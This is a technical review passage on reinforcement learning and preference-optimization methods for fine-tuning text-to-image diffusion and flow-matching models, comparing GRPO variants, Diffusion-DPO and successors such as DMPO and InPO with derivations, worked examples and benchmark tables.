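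Stepwise-Flow-GRPO had a larger advantage in a longer run, reaching 87% on GenEval after 400 GPU-hours, compared with 72% for Flow-GRPO. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the Flow-GRPO figure comes from the original paper, which used a different set-up. In some of the new experiments, including one on text in images, Flow-GRPO became unstable, although it had learned a similar task well in the original paper.

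Other methods distribute credit more simply. TempFlow-GRPO gives more weight to noisy steps, and Granular-GRPO trains only the first 8 of 16 steps. ReSC-Flow-GRPO (2026) also divides credit among parts of the image, since a picture can have a good background and a badly drawn hand.

Reinforcement learning makes the fastest progress on the early denoising steps, but training them can also do the most damage to variety. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) applied DDPO to a model that generates faces. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces became very similar, clustering around the face that had scored highest before training. Barceló and colleagues switched from the trained model back to the original partway through sampling and found that changes to the early, noisy steps had the greatest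 effect. To protect variety, they start from a finished image, add noise to an intermediate level and train only the remaining steps, which preserves the overall composition.

### Adding noise to fewer steps, or to none

DanceGRPO appeared at about the same time as Flow-GRPO and applies the same conversion to both diffusion and flow matching models, for images and video. It trains on a random selection of the denoising steps, typically 14 out of 25. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that training on fewer randomly selected steps made the results much worse.

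MixGRPO adds noise only within a short window of consecutive steps and runs the ordinary deterministic sampler everywhere else. It trains only on the steps in the window, which starts at the noisy end and moves towards the finished image as training proceeds. All the images in a group begin with the same noise, so any difference in reward must come from the noise added in the window. This lets MixGRPO assign credit to those few steps without any previews.

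Li and colleagues report that MixGRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's ImageReward score from 1.088 to 1.629, compared with 1.436 for DanceGRPO, in almost half the training time. A variant, MixGRPO-Flash, cut training time by 71% by using a more efficient solver for the deterministic steps after the window of random steps. The solver can't speed up the steps before the window, because the random steps would magnify its errors.

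He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, removed the added noise altogether. They start with one noise image $\epsilon^*$ and make 12 slightly different versions of it:

$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-s^2}\;\epsilon^*+s\,\delta^{(i)}$$

Here $\delta^{(i)}$ is fresh noise and $s$, usually 0.3, sets how far apart the versions are. The deterministic sampler turns them into 12 similar images. For training, the program picks one of the 12 trajectories as an anchor and defines an artificial policy that "jumps" from the anchor to trajectory $i$ with a probability that falls with distance:

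$$\pi_\theta(i)=\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert x_t^{(i)}-x_t^{(\theta)}\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(-\lVert x_t^{(k)}-x_t^{(\theta)}\rVert^2\big)}$$

The anchor's position, $x_t^{(\theta)}$, depends on the network's weights, so raising or lowering a trajectory's probability moves the anchor towards well-rewarded trajectories and away from badly rewarded ones. The jumps never happen when the model generates images. He et al. argue that the usual methods work in much the same way, pulling the deterministic result towards noisy variants that scored well.

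One pass through the network compares the anchor with all 12 trajectories, so the program needs only a few anchors per group. The sampler can also use fast solvers throughout. He et al. timed the methods on FLUX.1-dev. The table counts trained steps per image, so using 4 anchors for 12 images cuts the count to a third. HPSv2.1 was one of the training rewards for Neighbor GRPO, whereas UnifiedReward is an independent check.

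| Method | Sampling steps | Trained steps per image | Seconds per update | HPSv2.1 (0.310 before) | UnifiedReward (3.211 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | 14 | 238 | 0.371 | 3.156 |
| MixGRPO | 25 | 14 | 238 | 0.366 | 3.257 |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 8 | 4 | 129 | 0.343 | 3.148 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 4 | 142 | 0.359 | 3.262 |
| Neighbor GRPO, fast solver | 8 | 1.33 | 45 | 0.366 | 3.334 |

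These timings don't reproduce MixGRPO's saving over DanceGRPO, because He and colleagues trained 14 steps per image with both methods. Adding noise to fewer steps saves time only if the program also trains on fewer steps.

Except for MixGRPO-Flash, each method's time per update is roughly 4 seconds per sampling step plus 10 per trained step. The fastest version of Neighbor GRPO takes 193 seconds less per update than DanceGRPO. By this estimate, about 120 of those seconds come from training fewer steps and about 70 from sampling fewer steps. A full Neighbor GRPO run of 300 updates took about four hours on 32 H800 GPUs, or roughly 120 GPU-hours. DanceGRPO would need about 630 GPU-hours at the speed in the table. In a study with 46 participants, participants preferred Neighbor GRPO's images in 72% and 61% of comparisons against the two baseline methods.

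DDPO was attractive mainly because it used the exact likelihood of each denoising step. Neighbor GRPO replaces this with an invented probability based on distances, yet it trains faster and produces images that people prefer. Exact step likelihoods were a sound starting point, but they aren't necessary for good results. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* likewise notes that DiffusionNFT, which trains on re-noised images, needs far fewer updates than Flow-GRPO.

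### Choosing which prompts to train on

Some of the remaining inefficiency has little to do with denoising. Comparing a group of images, or a group of answers from a language model, gives almost no information if all of them are equally good or equally bad. Language-model researchers therefore already select prompts of suitable difficulty, but Bu, Ling and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AdaGRPO* that they knew of no earlier attempt to do so with GRPO for flow matching models.

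Bu and colleagues found that training on the easiest prompts in each batch made the model much worse, training on the hardest was barely better than random selection, and training on prompts of medium difficulty gave clear gains. AdaGRPO therefore generates one deterministic image for each candidate prompt and trains on the prompt whose image has a reward closest to the model's recent average. Comparing images only within a group gives the best image in a poor group a positive advantage even if the model usually does better, so AdaGRPO adds a second advantage, measured against the model's recent average over all prompts. Bu and colleagues report higher scores and more stable training when they combine both changes with Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO.

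## Diffusion-DPO: learning from preference pairs without exact likelihoods

Most human preference data for images consists of pairs of finished pictures. Pick-a-Pic v2, the training set in most of the experiments below, contains 851,293 pairs, excluding ties, for 58,960 prompts. Reward-gradient methods and reinforcement learning can use these pairs only by first training a reward model on them. Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO trains a diffusion model on the pairs directly and generates no images during training. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models.

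### From two trajectories to four denoising errors

DPO compares two log-likelihood ratios, neither of which can be computed exactly for a diffusion model. Wallace and colleagues worked around this in five steps, each with a tradeoff.

They began by moving the reward from the finished image to the whole trajectory. Let $R(c,x_{0:T})$ be a hidden reward for a trajectory, and let the reward of an image be its average over the trajectories by which the model could have produced that image:

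$$r(c,x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big]$$

Raters never saw the trajectories, so the data contain no information about how $R$ differs between two routes to the same picture.

The next step replaces the KL penalty on finished images with a penalty on trajectories, which is never smaller (DPOK uses the same bound). The objective then has the same form as the one for language models, with a trajectory in place of an answer, and DPO's algebra goes through unchanged. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give the resulting loss, here without the prompt:

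$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)$$

The labels $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser of the pair. For each image, the inner average equals the log-ratio that DPO needs plus an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right]=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)$$

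Training can therefore raise the winner's score by changing the route to the picture without making the picture more likely.

The third step makes it possible to train on one denoising step at a time. The log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum of $T$ terms, one per step, which equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. That average sits inside the function $-\log\sigma$, which is convex, so by Jensen's inequality moving it outside can only increase the loss:

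$$L\le-\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta T\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right]\right)$$

Under the bound, a good step no longer makes up for a bad one. Suppose the expression inside $\sigma$ is 3 at one step and −1 at another. Averaging these values first gives 1, for a loss of 0.31. The bound instead averages the two losses, which gives 0.68, most of it from the second step. Minimizing the bound therefore trains the model to rank the pair correctly at every step, although the raters ranked only the finished pictures.

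The noisy versions $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ should still come from the model's own posterior, which is intractable. The fourth step instead draws them from the forward process, by adding noise to the two finished images, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The log-ratios, summed over all timesteps, now average to the difference between two ELBOs, with the bias shown in the two-step example.

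Finally, all the distributions are Gaussian, so the remaining average over $x_{t-1}$ has a closed form, a difference of squared distances between means. These distances are proportional to errors in the predicted noise. Write $e_\theta=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ for the trained model's error and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The loss becomes

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\mathrm{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

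The derivation specifies the weights $\omega_t$, but Kang and colleagues note that most implementations treat them as constant. This loses the exact link to the ELBO, much as the simplified pre-training loss does. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* folds both $T$ and $\omega_t$ into $\beta$. This helps explain why $\beta$ is in the thousands here (2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for the larger SDXL), while 0.1 is normal for a language model.

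For each pair, the training program draws one noise level, adds noise to both images, runs both models on both noisy images and compares the four denoising errors. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, each pair takes the equivalent of eight forward passes, however many steps the sampler uses. By the same count, Flow-GRPO needs the equivalent of 1,200 forward passes for a group of 24 images, even with the sampler cut to 10 steps. Diffusion-DPO does need many pairs, though. A typical run has about 2,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each, which goes through Pick-a-Pic v2 nearly five times.

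### One update by hand

An invented example shows what the loss rewards. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on the noised winner and 0.1200 on the noised loser, and the factor $\beta T\omega_t$ is 1,000.

| Trained model | Winner's error | Loser's error | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.1000 | 0.1200 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on the winner, worse on the loser | 0.0995 | 0.1205 | 1 | 0.313 |
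| Worse on both, especially the loser | 0.1010 | 0.1230 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Better on both, especially the loser | 0.0980 | 0.1170 | −1 | 1.313 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in denoising error on the two pictures. In the third row, the model has become worse at denoising both, including the one people preferred, but it has the lowest loss in the table. In the last row, it has improved on both, but the loss has nearly doubled.

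The winner's error can't fall below zero, and in practice it can't fall much below the reference model's because some of the noise is unpredictable, but the loser's error can grow without limit. Once the easy improvements on the winner are gone, the remaining way to lower the loss is to raise the loser's error.

Whether this also damages the winner depends on the gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's weights. Up to a common factor, Diffusion-DPO moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w-s\,g_l)$ with $s=1$, so for a small step the winner's error changes by

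$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-s\,g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.75, then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.5$. The winner's error rises by $0.5\eta$ and the loser's by $2.5\eta$, so the loss still falls. This case is realistic because two pictures for the same prompt at the same noise level may well have similar gradients.

In this example, the winner is safe when $s$ is at most two thirds. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) builds on this idea by scaling down the loser's gradient according to its alignment with the winner's, so that, to first order, the winner's error doesn't rise. It reports consistent gains in automatic scores on three image models, with almost no extra computation. The guarantee weakens where the loss curves sharply, and the alignment estimate can be noisy.

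### Real trajectories or single ratings

D3PO avoids the forward-process substitution. According to *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* by Wu, Huang and colleagues, D3PO generates two images for a prompt and saves both trajectories. After a judge picks the better image, it applies the DPO loss to individual saved steps, where the likelihoods are exact.

D3PO's main drawback is that it needs new images and new judgements, because a dataset of finished pictures contains no trajectories. Storage is not a problem, since the saved latents are small. In Wu and colleagues' tests on animal prompts, D3PO raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.79 to 6.46, and DDPO raised it to a similar 6.57. Both methods use exact step likelihoods and new samples, so these results don't measure how much Diffusion-DPO loses by approximating.

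Diffusion-KTO needs only single ratings, not preference pairs. It compares each image's denoising improvement with a baseline, rather than comparing the winner's improvement with the loser's as Diffusion-DPO does. Training pushes the improvement above the baseline for liked images and below it for disliked ones. Diffusion-KTO keeps the forward-process approximation.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* includes scores for both methods and for a much simpler one, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images alone. All three used Pick-a-Pic v2. The table gives their PickScore and ImageReward scores on the dataset's test prompts.

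| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2066 | −0.15 | 0.2203 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 0.2124 | 0.50 | 0.2224 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2106 | 0.08 | 0.2256 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.2120 | 0.53 | – | – |

Imitating the winning images worked better than Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Diffusion-DPO worked better on SDXL. This is probably because of where the images came from. Pick-a-Pic's images come from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so even an average winner is a good example for the plain 1.5 model to copy. SDXL has little to learn from copying its own predecessor, so it learns mostly from the comparison between winner and loser. Much of the reported progress on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may therefore come from imitating better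 models.

### One label for a thousand noise levels

A preference label is a single bit, and Diffusion-DPO applies it at a noise level drawn at random from a thousand. If people chose a picture for its composition despite a badly drawn hand, the method applies the same label to the late denoising steps, which settle fine detail, as to the early ones. It therefore trains the model to favour the bad hand in those late steps.

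Kang and colleagues measured how the signal varies across ten bands of noise. For 5,000 validation pairs from Pick-a-Pic, they computed the implicit reward, which is how much better the trained model denoises an image than the reference does. In the noisiest bands, where the content of the picture takes shape, the rewards were smaller, and the winner less often had the higher reward.

Step-aware methods create a separate preference for each denoising step. SPO, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples several candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$. A reward model trained to score noisy images picks the best and the worst, and the DPO loss compares those two. Since the candidates share everything up to $x_t$, the label describes only the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$.

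Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, list SPO's weaknesses. Its reward model was trained on finished images with noise added, which reintroduces the forward process. The reward model also tends to favour texture, lighting and colour over layout, and SPO does little to improve how well images match their prompts. SPO needs a random sampler, so it doesn't suit deterministic flow matching models. It does do well on visual appeal, reaching a PickScore of 23.11 on SDXL in their comparison, higher than Diffusion-DPO's 22.61.

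TailorPO, from 2025, uses no special judge and instead predicts the clean image from each candidate and scores the prediction with an ordinary reward model. Wu and colleagues object that this score reflects the whole trajectory so far, so their method, RDPO, uses the change in score over the step. To compare the two rules, they sampled eight candidates at every generation step and kept the best one. The final images had an aesthetic score of 6.24 when they selected by the change in score and 6.02 when they selected by the score itself.

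The two rules should have picked the same candidates. All eight candidates come from the same $x_t$, so they have the same score before the step, and subtracting that score can't change their order. The difference must come from something else in the set-up. Subtracting the earlier score does matter in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, which compares images that have already diverged. The case for using pairs that share a starting point is sound, but this experiment doesn't support subtracting the earlier score.

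### When the rejected image becomes more likely

Wu and colleagues' other criticism, which has better evidence, is that the DPO loss falls whenever the winner gains on the loser, even if both become more probable. When they trained D3PO on three different rewards, the rejected samples became steadily more likely relative to the reference model in every case. This is the counterpart of the last row in the worked example, with the winner improving faster.

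They warn that rejected images may contain violence or deformities that the model should not produce more often, and that a model generalizes worse when it grows more confident about everything in its training set. In their tests, a model trained with D3PO on animal prompts scored 5.20 for aesthetics on Pick-a-Pic prompts, slightly below the 5.28 it scored before that training.

RDPO adds a penalty that switches on when a rejected step becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty targets a flaw in the DPO loss itself, which language models share. Approximate likelihoods don't cause this flaw, since D3PO's step likelihoods are exact. Adding the penalty to D3PO raised the aesthetic score on animal prompts from 6.46 to 7.33, and SPO and TailorPO improved by similar amounts. With ImageReward as the training reward, D3PO's ImageReward score rose from 0.95 to 1.14. When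 Wu and colleagues tripled the length of training, D3PO and SPO collapsed while RDPO kept improving. All of these are reward-model scores, and each scorer was also the training reward, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

### No point at which to stop

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* traces the weakness of Diffusion-DPO to the divergence it minimizes. When Diffusion-DPO is extended from two samples per prompt to many, its gradient matches that of the forward KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one (with both distributions suitably rescaled). Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the ideal model would produce. A network that can't reproduce the whole target therefore spreads probability across all of it, including the poor outputs that lie between good ones. Reverse KL penalizes output that the ideal model would avoid, so the network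 concentrates on the largest cluster of good outputs.

The proposed method, DMPO, uses the reverse divergence. It computes the same four errors and keeps both Jensen's inequality and the forward process. Let $u$ be the value inside $\sigma$ in the Diffusion-DPO loss and $p=\sigma(u)$ the implied chance of picking the winner. DMPO minimizes

$$p\,\log\frac{p}{1-\alpha}+(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{\alpha}$$

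With $\alpha=0.01$, the minimum is at $p=0.99$, or $u=\ln 99\approx4.6$. Diffusion-DPO's loss has no minimum and keeps falling as $u$ grows. This difference may matter as much as the direction of the divergence, because once $u$ reaches a finite target, making the model worse on the losing image no longer lowers the loss.

In a test with points on a plane, the preferred data formed two clusters, one with 60% of the points and the other with 40%. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples across the area, while DMPO gathered them in the larger cluster. DMPO's result is sharper, but it misses the smaller cluster, which is a drawback for users who want variety.

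Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, found nearly the opposite in a similar test. They used eight clusters and labelled half of them good. Diffusion-DPO overfitted, and with long training its output collapsed onto part of the target. The length of training and the value of $\beta$ could explain the difference between the two results. Neither toy experiment establishes how an image model behaves.

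Jiang and colleagues keep the Diffusion-DPO loss but train with it only briefly. During generation, they amplify the effect of that training by adding to the original model's prediction a multiple of the difference between the tuned and original predictions. A second version trains one model on the winners and another on the losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and adds a multiple of the difference between their predictions to the original model's. Neither model is trained to increase its error, so training can't drive the error up without limit. In their automatic measurements, both versions achieve higher rewards and more variety than Diffusion-DPO, but generating each image requires running two or three networks.

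A pair also hides how much better the winner was. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, score all the images for a prompt with a reward model and convert the scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to zero. Their method, LAIR, minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the implicit reward of image $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the brake. The minimum is at $s_i=Nw_i/(2\lambda)$, again a finite target, which is larger for images that stand out more. LAIR has to bring back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, though only to score a fixed dataset once.

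### A reference model that moves

Kang and colleagues think Diffusion-DPO changes the model too little. The loss compares the tuned model with a frozen copy of the starting model, and the two stay so close that their pictures often look almost the same. Lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000, which lets the tuned model move further from the copy, left the scores flat or slightly worse, and raising the learning rate fivefold ruined the model.

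They got better results by replacing the reference with the current model every 16 to 64 updates. In language models, this tends to bring the margin between winner and loser back towards zero. In Stable Diffusion, the margin and the denoising errors both kept growing, as in the third row of the worked example, until image quality broke down. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how far the reference has moved from the original model and freeze the reference once that distance reaches a set limit.

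They also draw noisy steps more often and give them more weight, to counter the weak signal there. The effect of each change on Stable Diffusion 1.5, measured by reward models, was as follows:

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 0.32 |
| More weight on noisy steps | 21.10 | 0.16 |
| Moving reference | 21.88 | 0.58 |
| Both | 21.93 | 0.65 |

Reweighting the timesteps made results worse when used alone and helped little when combined with the moving reference. If the uneven signal across timesteps were the main fault of Diffusion-DPO, reweighting should have helped more.

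### What the forward process costs

Kim and colleagues test the fourth step of the derivation most directly. Diffusion-DPO's target at each denoising step is the noise added to the finished image, which they replace with another network's prediction. The first version fine-tunes one model on the winners and a second on the losers, and uses their predictions as the two targets. Another version, which needs no human labels, uses the original model for both targets and deletes 40 to 70% of the words in the prompt to obtain the bad one.

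The method, DDSPO, removes only part of the approximation, because $x_t$ still comes from adding noise to a finished image. The comparison is otherwise clean, since Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with both losses on the same image pairs, made with intact and damaged prompts. They then ran two automatic tests of how well the images matched their prompts. FID again measures the distance from real images.

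| Model | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.0 |
| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.4 |

Diffusion-DPO achieved about three quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval and 85% on T2I-CompBench. The forward-process target therefore reduces the gain modestly. These differences may overstate its effect, because a network's prediction is a smoother target than a single random draw of noise, and smoother targets help training whether or not they are closer to the true reverse process.

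### Errors in the wrong direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, question the squared error itself. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible latents. An error along that region produces another plausible picture, while an error that leaves it produces one that looks wrong, but the squared error weights both equally. They trained a small model on a circle embedded in 32 dimensions and labelled the right half as preferred. Diffusion-DPO moved the samples to the right, but many left the circle.

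Their method, APO, adds a second term to each of the four errors:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert J^{\top}\delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the error in the predicted noise and $J$ contains the derivatives of the reference model's prediction with respect to its input. Errors are weighted more heavily in directions where that prediction changes quickly, which tend to lead away from natural images. The code estimates the term with one additional pass through the reference model per image. This reasoning justifies the weighting better for the winner than for the loser. The loss still increases the loser's error, and now does so most strongly in the sensitive directions.

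APO needed 900 training updates, compared with about 2,000 for Diffusion-DPO, and took roughly half the time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, it reached a PickScore of 22.01, compared with 21.55 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.72 for Diffusion-SDPO. Wang and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge 50 sets of SDXL images each. Each set showed images from the untrained model, Diffusion-DPO and APO side by side in random order. They report that people chose APO in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality.

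### What the reward models measure

Apart from APO's human study, the evidence above for better images consists of automatic scores. PickScore is especially problematic because it was trained on the same Pick-a-Pic choices as the diffusion models. The following win rates are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. A rate of 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
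|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO against Diffusion-DPO | 73% | 77% | 68% |
| DMPO against fine-tuning on winners | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| DMPO against Diffusion-KTO | 69% | 51% | 50% |
| Kang and colleagues against Diffusion-DPO | 75% | 71% | 66% |
| Kang and colleagues against fine-tuning on winners | 72% | 50% | 53% |
| Kang and colleagues against Diffusion-KTO | 75% | 52% | 52% |

Both methods clearly beat Diffusion-DPO. Their advantage almost disappears against training that simply imitates the winners or learns from single ratings, except when images are scored by PickScore. Kang and colleagues' method did better on two other prompt sets, winning 56 to 58% of comparisons with imitation when scored by HPSv2 and 58 to 64% when scored by ImageReward. On SDXL, DMPO's win rate against Diffusion-DPO fell to about 51% on PickScore for two of the test sets, though it was still 67 to 72% on HPSv2.

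In a human study of DMPO, people who didn't know which model had made which picture gave 1,500 judgements across 100 prompts. DMPO beat every other method tested, including imitation and Diffusion-KTO, on general preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. Its advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore more than an artefact of PickScore, but the study did not include SDXL, where Diffusion-DPO itself works much better.

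## InPO and few-step models: shortening the chain

Diffusion-DPO mixes each finished image with random noise, but the model might never produce the resulting noisy version while generating that image. InPO (Inversion Preference Optimization) instead looks for noise that fits the image. Lu and colleagues present it as a remedy for the long chain of steps and the intractable reverse process. Other researchers shorten the chain itself by training models that generate an image in eight steps or fewer.

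### One jump from every noise level

Lu and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO learns slowly because it defines the reward on a whole trajectory, so a single label has to cover every denoising step. They treat the model as a one-step generator at each noise level, using its noise prediction to estimate the finished image directly, as ReFL does. The hidden reward and the KL penalty then involve only the finished image and one noisy version of it. The derivation still needs approximations, such as assuming that the trained and reference models are equally likely to produce any given noisy version.

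The final loss compares the same four denoising errors as Diffusion-DPO, and only the noise differs. InPO finds a suitable $x_t$ first and works out which noise, mixed with the real image, would have produced it:

$$\tau_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

### Running the sampler backwards

Ideally, the network would predict exactly the noise in $x_t$, so that one jump would return the original image. Finding such noise means solving an equation that contains the network, which takes too long for every training image. Lu and colleagues use inversion instead. They start from the finished image and run the deterministic sampler in reverse, usually in 10 steps, adding the predicted noise where the sampler would remove it.

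A one-number example shows the difference. Suppose the "images" follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the network is perfect, and the noise level has $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=0.6$. The best noise prediction is then $0.6\,x_t$. For an image with value 1:

| Choice of noise | Noise | Noisy image $x_t$ | Image after one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
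| Another random draw | 1 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| Inversion with very small steps | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Exact solution of the equation | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

With random noise, the jump can land far from the image that people rated. Inversion brings the jump closer but not exactly to that image, because inversion finds the $x_t$ that the full deterministic sampler, rather than a single jump, would turn back into the image.

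Lu and colleagues call Diffusion-DPO's random noise a rough approximation. That is fair for a deterministic sampler, where each image has only one possible $x_t$. But for a noisy sampler with a perfect network, random noise from the forward process would be exactly right. Inversion therefore improves on Diffusion-DPO mainly for the many models that generate images deterministically.

### Fewer pairs, more work per pair

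Lu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, using H800 GPUs. The table gives median scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. HPS, like PickScore, predicts human preference.

| Training | GPU-hours | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.72 | 26.65 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | – | 21.65 | 28.03 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 204.8 | 21.27 | 27.43 |
| InPO from the base model, 10 inversion steps | 57.6 | 21.76 | 28.24 |
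| InPO from the fine-tuned model, 3 inversion steps | 36.0 | 21.83 | 28.51 |
| InPO from the fine-tuned model, 10 inversion steps | 57.6 | 21.89 | 28.52 |
| InPO from the fine-tuned model, 30 inversion steps | 136.0 | 21.96 | 28.57 |

Diffusion-DPO took 3.6 times as much compute as InPO. Lu and colleagues also claim that Diffusion-KTO took 18.4 times as much as InPO, which would be about 1,060 GPU-hours.

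At the usual 10 steps, inversion takes more than half of InPO's computation. Going from 3 to 30 inversion steps added 100 GPU-hours, or about 3.7 per step, so 10 steps take about 37 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 25 for everything else.

The saving must therefore come from using less data. InPO trains for 400 updates of 1,024 pairs each, or about 410,000 pairs, a tenth as many as in a typical Diffusion-DPO run. If both runs in the table had these lengths, InPO used nearly three times as much compute per pair.

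This weakens the idea that the long chain made Diffusion-DPO inefficient. Diffusion-DPO and InPO both draw one noise level for each pair from the same thousand levels, and neither runs the generation chain during training. InPO also adds a short chain of its own. Its speed fits the other half of the diagnosis better, because inversion replaces the forward process's noisy versions with ones closer to the model's own. Inversion may also help by avoiding random noise, which contains a part no network can predict and so makes the training signal less consistent.

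### What the InPO comparison leaves open

The best InPO model started from a checkpoint that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the winning images. That fine-tuning alone achieved about four fifths of the final gain in PickScore and already gave a better result than Diffusion-DPO. The table gives 57.6 hours whether InPO started from this checkpoint or from the base model, so the figure apparently excludes the fine-tuning time.

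InPO from the base model still improved PickScore by 1.04, nearly twice as much as Diffusion-DPO's 0.56, so the better starting point explains only a small part of InPO's lead. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include Diffusion-DPO stopped after the same 410,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in training comes from inversion and how much from ending the run sooner. Making the inversion more accurate by going from 3 to 30 steps changed PickScore by only 0.12 points, which also suggests caution about crediting inversion.

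The SDXL experiment avoids the problem of the starting point because Lu and colleagues skipped fine-tuning on the winners, which makes that model worse. They trained SDXL for 400 updates and report a 4.2-fold speed-up over Diffusion-DPO. The win rates below are for InPO against SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO, on two sets of prompts. CLIP measures how well an image matches its text.

| Prompts | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
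|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 benchmark | 59% | 66% | 56% | 47% |
| Parti-Prompts | 57% | 60% | 57% | 42% |

InPO's images score higher than Diffusion-DPO's on preference models but match their prompts slightly less well. Participants in a user study preferred InPO, but the study had only 16 people. The evidence that InPO trains faster is reasonably good, but the claim that it produces better images depends mostly on reward models.

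### Reinforcement learning on eight steps

Methods that generate new images during training benefit more from a short chain, because they must run every step to produce each image. Distillation shortens the chain by training a student model to reproduce in a few steps what its teacher does in many. A consistency model is a student that learns to jump from any point on the teacher's deterministic trajectory to the finished image. To improve the result, the sampler adds some noise back and jumps again.

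*RL for Consistency Models* treats each jump and the noise added after it as one action. The action is a draw from a Gaussian, so DDPO's policy gradient applies with little change. The experiments used 8 steps for most tasks, compared with 50 for DDPO, and started from a distilled version of the model that DDPO trained.

On the aesthetic task, the consistency model reached a similar score in one-seventeenth of the training time. It took about a quarter of the time to generate each image and about a sixth of the steps to train on it, which can't explain the whole speedup. The model must also have learned roughly three or four times as much from each reward query. This result supports the long-chain explanation more directly than InPO does, although the different starting models could account for part of the speedup.

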